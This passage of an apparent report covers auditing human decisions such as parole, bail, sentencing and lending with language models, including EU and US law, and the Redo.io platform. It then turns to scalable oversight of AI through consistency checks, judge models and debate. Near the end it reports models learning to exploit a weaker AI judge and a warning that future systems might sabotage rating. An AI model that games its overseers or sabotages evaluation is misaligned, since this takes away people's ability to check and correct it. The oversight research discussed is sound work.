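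In June, the National Assembly adopted the first two amendments, which deleted the plan. In the final text that the Sénat passed on 9 July, Article 10 is about pre-trial detention. The Constitutional Council approved most of the law two weeks later, as LCP's *Justice criminelle* (2026) reported.

The 2019 ban remains, though K/Bidi and colleagues' argument about private firms also applies to it. A law firm that quietly ranks judges for its own clients is hard to catch, while a researcher is easier to catch because they have to publish. Another proposal, the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 94*, would have extended the ban to analysis of lawyers. That would have made audits harder still, because a good lawyer can affect the result of a case and auditors often have to allow for this.

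### Audits under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict rules for AI systems in uses it classes as high-risk. These include helping judges research and apply the law, selecting job applicants, monitoring employees' performance, assessing creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits, and admitting or grading students. The list covers most of the institutions anyone would want to audit. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

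The exemption in Article 6(3)(c) seems to fit audits for inconsistency. It covers systems intended to detect patterns in decisions, or deviations from earlier patterns, as long as the systems are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The Act's preamble gives the example of software that checks whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. A provider that relies on the exemption has to document its reasons.

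The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or performance at work. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to several kinds of audit.

| Audit | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking finished decisions for missing reasons, with human review | Probably | It evaluates the document, not a person |
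| Alerting a judge to an unusual draft | Probably not | The human assessment is not complete |
| Rating parole candidates' remorse | Probably not | It profiles the candidates |
| Ranking recruiters by severity for their manager | Probably not | It profiles the recruiters |

The preamble's teacher example is harder to classify. Comparing the grades a teacher gives with that teacher's usual pattern looks like an evaluation of their work, which would make it profiling, yet the preamble treats it as exempt. Until a court or regulator settles this, an auditor who wants to rely on the exemption would be safer reporting results by department than scoring each teacher. University researchers may avoid the problem, because the Act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

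The Act also permits the use of sensitive data to find bias in AI systems, but this permission does not extend to human decisions. Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems process data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must restrict access to the data, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and show that other data, such as synthetic records, would not work. A bank could use this permission to test its credit-scoring model, but not to test whether its loan officers treat ethnic groups differently. For that, it would need another legal basis under data protection law, such as the applicants' explicit consent.

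Under the 2024 text, the duties for these high-risk uses were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Institutions should check the date in the current consolidated text before planning an audit around it.

### American law targets bias more than noise

American discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another without a good enough justification. Audits of outcomes mostly produce evidence of disparate impact, and the federal government has been trying to remove disparate impact as a ground for liability.

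In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority, but an executive order can't repeal a statute. Workers can still sue, though the government is less likely to help them.

Disparate impact claims have a weaker legal basis in lending, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact explicitly and lenders' liability has rested largely on a federal regulation, Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from the regulation in November 2025, so a lender has to check whether the current wording still includes it. Mortgage lenders also have to follow the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in 2015. Some states have their own laws.

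None of these laws prohibits noise as such. If one recruiter invites 20 percent of applicants to interview and a colleague invites 40 percent of similar ones, the stricter recruiter's applicants have no discrimination claim unless a protected group did worse.

Pattern noise can help an employer in court. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together, partly because local managers set pay and promotions at their own discretion and the women had not shown that the managers used that discretion in a common way. An audit that found some managers favouring men and others favouring women would have supported Wal-Mart's argument.

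American law also gives lenders little protection if they audit themselves. Regulation B has allowed a lender to keep the results of some self-tests confidential, but only if the test creates information that isn't already in its loan files, for example by sending trained people to pose as customers. An audit in which a language model reads existing files probably wouldn't qualify. A rejected applicant's lawyer could then demand the results, which gives lenders a strong reason not to run one.

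### How a finding becomes a remedy

Even a convincing audit may not help the people it concerns. According to Hong, California's parole board will bring a refused candidate's next hearing forward only if there is new evidence or a change in circumstances, and a court can overturn the refusal only if the record contains "no modicum" of evidence that the candidate is dangerous. Proof that the commissioner is much harsher than others would rarely meet the court's test, because almost every file contains some unfavourable evidence.

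California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 gives defendants a more direct way to challenge criminal charges and sentences. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court had ruled that defendants must prove intentional discrimination in their own case, so statistics about the whole system were not enough. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) explains that the California law rejects this approach and lets defendants use statistics to argue that prosecutors in the county sought more serious charges, or that the court imposed a more severe sentence, than in similar cases. A later amendment extended the law to people already convicted.

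The defendant must first present facts showing a "substantial likelihood" of a violation. They can ask the court to order prosecutors to hand over relevant data. They must then prove the violation at a hearing before the court considers a remedy.

A state committee found only three statistical claims that trial courts had decided on the merits after a hearing. The courts denied two because they rejected the expert's method and because the defence had given no examples of people charged differently for similar conduct. A statistical audit can't supply those examples by itself, but a language model could search police reports and court files for them, and a lawyer could then check each one.

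### Redo.io

Komarla founded Redo.io, a free, open-source platform that helps lawyers prepare these claims. It holds 95,000 California prison records, obtained through public records requests. Komarla estimates that the platform can do in about an hour what would otherwise take weeks or months and cost thousands of dollars.

A lawyer first defines the comparison. For example, they might select everyone sentenced to prison in Contra Costa County for robbery with a firearm, leave out people with earlier violent convictions, and compare Black prisoners with white ones. Ordinary code then calculates the statistics. Komarla chose not to use a language model for this step because general-purpose models often miscalculate p-values and scored only 58 percent on one test of statistical and causal reasoning. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, then writes a report explaining the results.

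The report has to explain both relative risk, which compares probabilities, and the odds ratio, which compares odds, because the two are easy to confuse. The table uses invented figures for how many people in each group received a longer sentence because of a firearm.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Relative risk (95% interval) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2.0 (0.5 to 8.6) | 2.67 |
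| County B | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 2.0 (1.3 to 3.2) | 2.67 |
| County C | 40 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 | 2.0 (1.2 to 3.4) | 2.04 |

Black defendants were twice as likely to get the longer sentence in all three counties. Reporting that they were 2.67 times as likely in County B would confuse the odds ratio with the relative risk. The two are close only when the outcome is rare, as in County C. The doubling in County A is weak evidence because, with ten people in each group, the interval includes 1, the value for no difference.

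Komarla tested GPT-5-mini on 30 reports covering different counties, sentences, ethnic groups and criminal records. People with at least advanced undergraduate training in statistics scored each report from 0 to 1 on several criteria, and so did GPT-5-mini itself.

| Criterion | Score from GPT-5-mini | Score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing gaps to systemic factors | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Explaining p-values | 0.89 | 0.84 |
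| Explaining the data's limitations | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Comparing the statistical methods | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Explaining sample size (three scores) | 0.49–0.50 | 0.59–0.61 |
| Overall | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The low scores for sample size are the most worrying. The reports usually gave the number of people in each group but often did not explain what a small or unbalanced sample meant for the result. A lawyer without statistical training might present County A's figures as confidently as County B's.

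The perfect score for attribution means less than it seems to, because the prompt told the model to attribute gaps to systemic factors and not to inherent criminality. A report that attributed every gap to the system, whatever the data showed, could get full marks. Avoiding racist explanations is a sound aim, but the statistics can't show that the system caused a gap, since the cases may also have differed in ways the lawyer did not control for.

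Komarla argues that fixed templates could not replace the model, because the results can combine in 16,384 (2¹⁴) ways. That figure assumes a separate template for every combination. A program could instead choose one of two sentences for each of the 14 yes-or-no features, which would take 28 sentences, plus extra ones for cases where the methods disagree. The program would also warn about a small sample every time. A better design might have the program write the warnings and leave only the connecting text to the model.

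### What the prison records leave out

Good explanations can't make up for missing cases. Redo.io's records leave out misdemeanours, juvenile cases, charges that didn't lead to a conviction, and people who were convicted but not sent to prison.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 100 | 100 |
| Sent to prison | 80 | 50 |
| Sentenced to more than ten years | 40 | 25 |

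In the prison records, half of each group has a sentence of more than ten years, so the relative risk is 1 and there seems to be no disparity. Among everyone convicted, 40 percent of Black defendants and 25 percent of white defendants got such a sentence, a relative risk of 1.6. The gap doesn't appear in the prison records because they leave out defendants the court sent home, and the court sent home a larger share of the white defendants. Claims about charging are even harder to test with these data, since the people prosecutors treated most leniently may never have been convicted.

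The platform also makes it easy to try many comparisons. Komarla presents this as an advantage because the law does not specify which factors to control for, and a lawyer can quickly respond to a judge's objection. But if a lawyer tried 20 independent comparisons in a county with no disparity, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 percent level would be 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real comparisons overlap, so the actual chance would be lower, but the court still needs to know how many comparisons the lawyer tried.

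Komarla concludes that the reports can speed up the early stages of a claim, but a lawyer must review them before they go to court. That seems right for a preliminary filing, where the aim is to justify a closer look. A full hearing would need better data and an expert who can defend the choice of comparison.

### Safeguards and who carries them out

The people running an audit, the people whose decisions it examines and the people affected by those decisions all have reasons to distrust each other. The table assigns each safeguard to someone who can carry it out.

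| Safeguard | Who carries it out |
|---|---|
| Publish a protocol before the analysis | The auditor |
| Log every prompt, model version, output and comparison | The auditor, with a copy held by an independent body |
| Review flagged cases | People outside the decision-maker's chain of command |
| Give decision-makers a right of reply | The auditor, before publication |
| Notify affected people and reopen cases | The institution, or a court if it refuses |
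| Repeat the analysis | An outside team with secure access to the records |
| Limit the use of results in discipline | The legislature or the institution's governing body, before the audit |

The protocol should state which factors may legitimately affect a decision, how the auditor will choose the gold sample, and who will see results about named individuals. The log has to include the model's raw outputs as well as the prompts, because the provider may withdraw the model before anyone can repeat the analysis. For a claim under the Racial Justice Act, the log should also list the comparisons that found nothing, though lawyers may resist handing these to the other side.

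An outside team should be able to redo the audit from the original records. If it receives only the auditor's table of extracted facts, it can check the arithmetic but will repeat every mistake the model made in reading the files. The institution can provide a secure computer for the work, so that sensitive files never leave its control. Hong's experience suggests why the institution should not choose the team.

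Decision-makers need enough information to give a useful reply to an audit. A commissioner should receive the flagged cases, the cases the auditor compared them with, and the range of results that chance alone could produce. The commissioner may be able to point out that they handled all the hearings for young offenders, or that a confidential report explains a refusal. The auditor should correct factual errors and publish the reply with the findings, but the commissioner should have no veto.

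### Reopening cases

Notifying the right people is difficult when an audit shows that a decision-maker was unusually harsh but not which decisions were wrong. In the earlier example of two commissioners, X would have released at least about 100 of the 200 candidates Y refused, but nobody knows which ones. If the board decides that X's standard was right, it has to offer all 200 a new hearing. Notifying only the candidates a model flagged would leave out any wrongly refused candidates it missed.

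Before Y's refusals are reheard, the board has to decide whose standard was right. If X was too lenient, rehearing them under X's standard would repeat X's mistakes. To decide, someone has to read a random sample of both commissioners' cases. A different commissioner, assigned at random, should conduct the new hearings, and candidates should have a lawyer. Hong notes that they currently have no right to an appointed lawyer when they ask for a review of a refusal.

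An institution should generally reopen a past decision only to benefit the person affected. It would be cruel to send someone back to prison years later because an audit found that their commissioner had been lenient. The institution can still correct unjustified leniency in future cases.

### Using audits for discipline

Audit results can be useful in training, but they are a poor basis for punishment. Some decision-makers will look unusual by chance, and an unusual record isn't misconduct, since the outlier may be the one applying the law correctly. The risk of losing their jobs over a low rank also pressures people to conform, as China's alerts to judges' superiors do.

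It would be reasonable to give individual results to the decision-maker first, and to order an independent review of their cases if the results show a serious pattern. Discipline should follow only if the reviewers find a breach of the rules in the case files. For example, a commissioner who repeatedly refuses parole solely because of the original crime is breaking California law, which reviewers could prove from the transcripts but not from a low grant rate.

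## What these audits imply for the oversight of AI systems

Most audits of human decisions look for decisions that conflict with each other, with the file or with the rules, because the right decision is often unknown. For example, reviewers can prove from a transcript that a commissioner broke the law without knowing whether the candidate was dangerous.

People who supervise AI systems, like those who audit parole decisions, often have to oversee work they cannot reliably check unaided. Methods for doing this with AI systems are called scalable oversight. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "amplified oversight" instead, because "scalable" can also mean just coping with a large volume. Volume is the main problem in parole audits, since a lawyer can read any one transcript but not 35,000. When an AI system outperforms its supervisor, however, the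 supervisor may be unable to judge even a single answer.

### Contradictions as proof of error

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed testing such systems with rules that a person can verify without knowing the right answer. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup must give the team at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage. In symbols, a model f is consistent if

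P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here the x's are questions and f(x) is the model's answer. P is a relation between the questions, such as one event requiring the other, and Q is the relation that must then hold between the answers.

In an experiment on bail decisions, Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, short descriptions of 1,560 real defendants and asked whether each should be released. They also made ten altered versions of each description, five with a better criminal record and five with a worse one. A worse record should never help a defendant, but the model's answers broke this rule for 78 defendants, or 5 percent. Only ten of these cases were complete reversals between yes and no, and the rest involved the answer "undecided". Fluri and colleagues think the rate was low because each description contained only a few facts. Full case records would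 give a model many more opportunities to give inconsistent answers.

One test used a model built on BERT that predicted violations in European Court of Human Rights cases. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact that carried the most weight in the model flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. An auditor who tests only random changes could therefore think a model is much steadier than it is.

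If a model refuses bail to a defendant and grants it to the same person with a worse record, at least one answer is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. Counting contradictions therefore gives a minimum number of errors. If 100 separate pairs of answers contain 20 contradictions, at least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong, and all 200 could be. Passing the check doesn't show that the answers are correct, since a model that refused everyone bail would always pass. A contradiction also proves an error only if the rule it breaks has no exceptions. For example, two judges who decide the same file differently may both be within their discretion.

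An AI system can outperform people and still contradict itself. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69 percentage points when given the same position rotated or mirrored in ways that make no difference to the game.

Paleka and Sudhir (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, scored contradictions by how much a trader could earn from them. Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning an election. By its estimates, a ticket that pays $1 if a party wins is worth 60 cents. A trader could sell the model one ticket on each party for a total of $1.20, pay out $1 on the winner and keep 20 cents. Models with better consistency scores also tended to forecast more accurately.

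That makes consistency a useful early sign of quality, but probably a worse one for models trained to pass the checks. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between the two answers fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but serious contradictions between answers to reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

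### Models that judge other models

Developers often use language models to grade the answers of other models, and these judge models contradict themselves too. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B score answers out of five and also choose the better answer in each pair. The scores conflicted with the choices in 23 percent of pairs.

The researchers attribute the conflicts mainly to the coarse scale. Suppose the model puts a 60 percent probability on a score of 4 for each of two answers, with the remaining 40 percent on 5 for the first and on 3 for the second. Both answers get a 4, although the model may prefer the first in a direct comparison. Weighting the scores by their probabilities gives averages of 4.4 and 3.6. Using averages like these on a finer scale reduced the conflicts to 15 percent. An auditor could do the same with ratings of remorse.

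*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, November 2026) showed that judge models apply a rule more leniently when it is one of many, a problem that rounding can't explain. The study used 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Six judge models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, checked each of 500 exchanges between users and AI systems against one rule at a time and then against the whole set.

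In an example from Liao and colleagues, a user who felt "a bit buzzed" asked about taking the wheel from a drunker driver, and the AI system told them to do it. A judge model that checked only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour reported a violation. The same model reported no violations when it was given all 57 rules at once.

Liao and colleagues counted a model as inconsistent on an exchange if its verdict on the whole set of rules differed from what its verdicts on the separate rules implied. The rate rose from roughly 10–30 percent with two rules to 40–80 percent with 57. Some of the rise could come from false alarms, which add up across the separate checks. If a model wrongly reported a violation in a random 2 percent of checks, it would report at least one in 4 percent of exchanges with two rules and in 68 percent with 57 (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). False alarms can't add up when verdicts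 are compared one rule at a time, but 65 to 79 percent of rules, depending on the model, still showed a significant shift in that comparison, nearly always towards fewer violations. Many of the largest shifts were on matters of style, such as being concise, but the rule about preventing imminent harm was affected too.

The researchers tried three remedies:

- Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict reduced inconsistency in three models and increased it in two.
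- Training Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight Google model, to match its own separate verdicts reduced its inconsistency from 71 to 38 percent on new exchanges.
- Rewriting the rules to be clearer, with explicit priorities and exemptions, made about 20 percent of exchanges consistent and 4 percent inconsistent.

None of this shows which verdicts were right, because there is no set of correct answers for the rules. A lenient reading may sometimes be correct, since one rule can justify an exception to another. Liao and colleagues point out that they could have trained the separate verdicts to match the overall one instead, which would also have removed contradictions.

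The finding also matters for audits of people. An auditor might give a model California's fifteen parole factors and ask whether a parole denial misapplied any of them. It would be safer to also ask about each factor separately, then have people read a random sample of the cases where the two methods disagree.

Close agreement with people can be ambiguous too. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 judge models with three people who had scored the same 1,994 answers. Four models agreed with the people noticeably more than the people agreed with each other. Han and colleagues say this could mean that the models were more reliable or that they oversimplified difficult judgments.

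### Finding mistakes in human labels

Models can also audit the people whose judgments train and test AI systems. In the parole project, some of the research assistants' mistakes had affected the models that learned from their labels. Hong found a simple way to look for such mistakes. A pre-trained language model learns the task from part of the labelled data, and the auditor then calculates its loss on each of the remaining records:

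loss = −log(probability the model gives to the human label)

Suppose the model gives a film review a 95 percent probability of being negative. If a person labelled it negative, the loss is 0.05, but if they labelled it positive, the loss is 3.0. The auditor rereads the records with the highest losses first.

In a set of 25,000 film reviews, the best version of this method picked out 1,310 for rereading. Crowd workers agreed on a different label for 328 of them, upheld the original label for 401 and could not agree on the other 581. Hong counts the last group as errors too, which gives a success rate of 69 percent, but the rate is 25 percent if only the clear mistakes count. Even so, the method finds both mistakes and ambiguous cases with little rereading.

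The method works less well when most labellers make the same mistake, because a model trained on their labels learns that mistake too. Hong tested the method on tweets in which people had labelled each word's part of speech. When the errors came mainly from individual workers and made up 5 percent of the labels, 66 percent of the flags were right. When the majority made the errors, only 48 percent were right, even though errors were four times as common.

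### When AI helps people check AI

Jain and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. A fact-checking model was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for the majority view of the human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the model 60.5 percent. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

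The effect of AI assistance depended on what the raters saw. On the low-confidence sentences, search results and quotations raised individual raters' accuracy from 71 to 79 percent where the model's own verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Where the model was wrong, adding its reasoning and verdict made raters less accurate than they were without assistance.

When people who had the search results and quotations judged the low-confidence sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent. Practice may explain part of this gain, since the assisted raters worked later and may have taken part in earlier rating. In a later round, unassisted raters had improved so much that the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

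In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach with GPT-5-mini on questions from nine sources. Combining people and AI scored only 0.4 percentage points higher than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, and confidence was a poor predictor of which ones. On tests of deception, the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right.

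Breaking these tests into smaller questions did not help either. For instance, when an AI system's suspicious behaviour was hidden in a conversation about gardening, the model might produce questions about gardening but none about whether the system was being deceptive. The participants weren't experts, and experts might have added more.

Another form of assistance is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two claims about unfamiliar technologies. They were right 41.3 percent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. Hearing from a single AI adviser did not help. The improvement is encouraging, but the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to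 start with a false belief, and random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though chance could explain the fall.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps only when the critic gives the judge a usable advantage and that almost all the benefit comes from the critic's opening statement.

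Style can also influence the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches using tactics such as jargon, extra length and faulty logic. Verdicts moved an average of 8.6 percentage points towards that side, which sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training a model to win debates would also select for whatever sways judges.

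AI assistance can also make people look more consistent without improving their judgment. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial with a conference paper that its original reviewers had rated 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who worked from the same AI-written critique rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The standard deviation fell from 1.8 to 0.4, which a noise audit would count as a large improvement, even though the four may have agreed only because the shared critique anchored their ratings.

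### When corrected judgments train the next model

These problems can reinforce each other when a model trained on human judgments audits those judgments and developers train the next model on the corrected versions. Suppose people label 1,000 AI answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and 100 of the answers are unacceptable because of a subtle problem. The labellers miss the problem in 90 of those answers and catch it in ten. They also make 40 careless mistakes on the other answers, so 130 labels are wrong.

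A model trained on these labels learns to accept the subtle problem but gets everything else right. It disagrees with 50 labels: the 40 careless mistakes and the 10 answers where someone caught the subtle problem. The table shows what happens if reviewers defer to every flag.

| | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the model | 95% | 100% |
| Labels that are right | 87% | 90% |
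| Subtle problems caught | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The labels are more accurate overall, but the audit has removed every example from which the next model could have learned about the subtle problem. The model would get a perfect score if tested against the corrected labels. The earlier noise calculation with three readers would miss the problem too, because the model and the labellers share the mistake.

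*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gives direct evidence of part of this circle. In an experiment with 410 people, those who saw a model's suggestions moved their labels towards them. They worked no faster but felt more confident. Models scored much higher against these labels than against labels from people who had worked without suggestions. Hong also warns that using a model to clean test data may favour similar models in later comparisons.

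### Safeguards that carry over

Blind second readings would protect the ten correct labels in the example. If reviewers judge each answer before they learn what the model or the first labeller said, they can't defer to the flag. The developer should also keep the original labels, so that someone can later undo a bad correction.

Random human checks would also help if they include answers on which the model and the labellers agree. A random sample of 200 answers from the example would contain about 20 with the subtle problem. As in institutional audits, the people who read the sample should be independent. Here, they should be independent of the labellers and preferably of the company that trained the model.

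All of this requires someone who can recognise the problem. A panel of senior examiners can usually decide what an exam script deserves, but there may be no equivalent panel for an AI system's work at the limits of human knowledge. Supervisors would then have to rely on consistency checks, later outcomes, and assistance that shows people evidence without a verdict.

### How AI systems differ from judges

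In some ways, AI systems are easier to audit than people. A judge who sees the same case twice may remember it, but a model can answer the same question a thousand times with no memory of earlier answers, so an auditor can measure occasion noise directly. When Fluri and colleagues repeated identical forecasting questions, randomness accounted for less than 20 percent of the serious contradictions they had found between answers to reworded questions. Auditors can also change one fact while keeping everything else the same. Developers can log everything the model received, and a detail missing from that input, such as a candidate's demeanour, can't have affected the decision.

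When a court randomly assigns cases among 50 judges, auditors can find some of the judges' mistakes by comparing their decisions. If one AI system replaced all the judges, this comparison would be impossible because the same system would decide every case. Auditors would have to compare its decisions with those of people or other models.

AI systems may also adapt to their auditor. Staff can learn to write drafts that satisfy checking software, and training can teach a model to do the same over thousands of examples. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training models to debate before a weaker AI judge improved their mathematical reasoning but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Jain and colleagues warn that future systems might deliberately sabotage the rating process.

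Auditors should keep some checks out of training, replace them regularly and search actively for failures. In the chess experiments, a program that searched for troublesome positions found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did.
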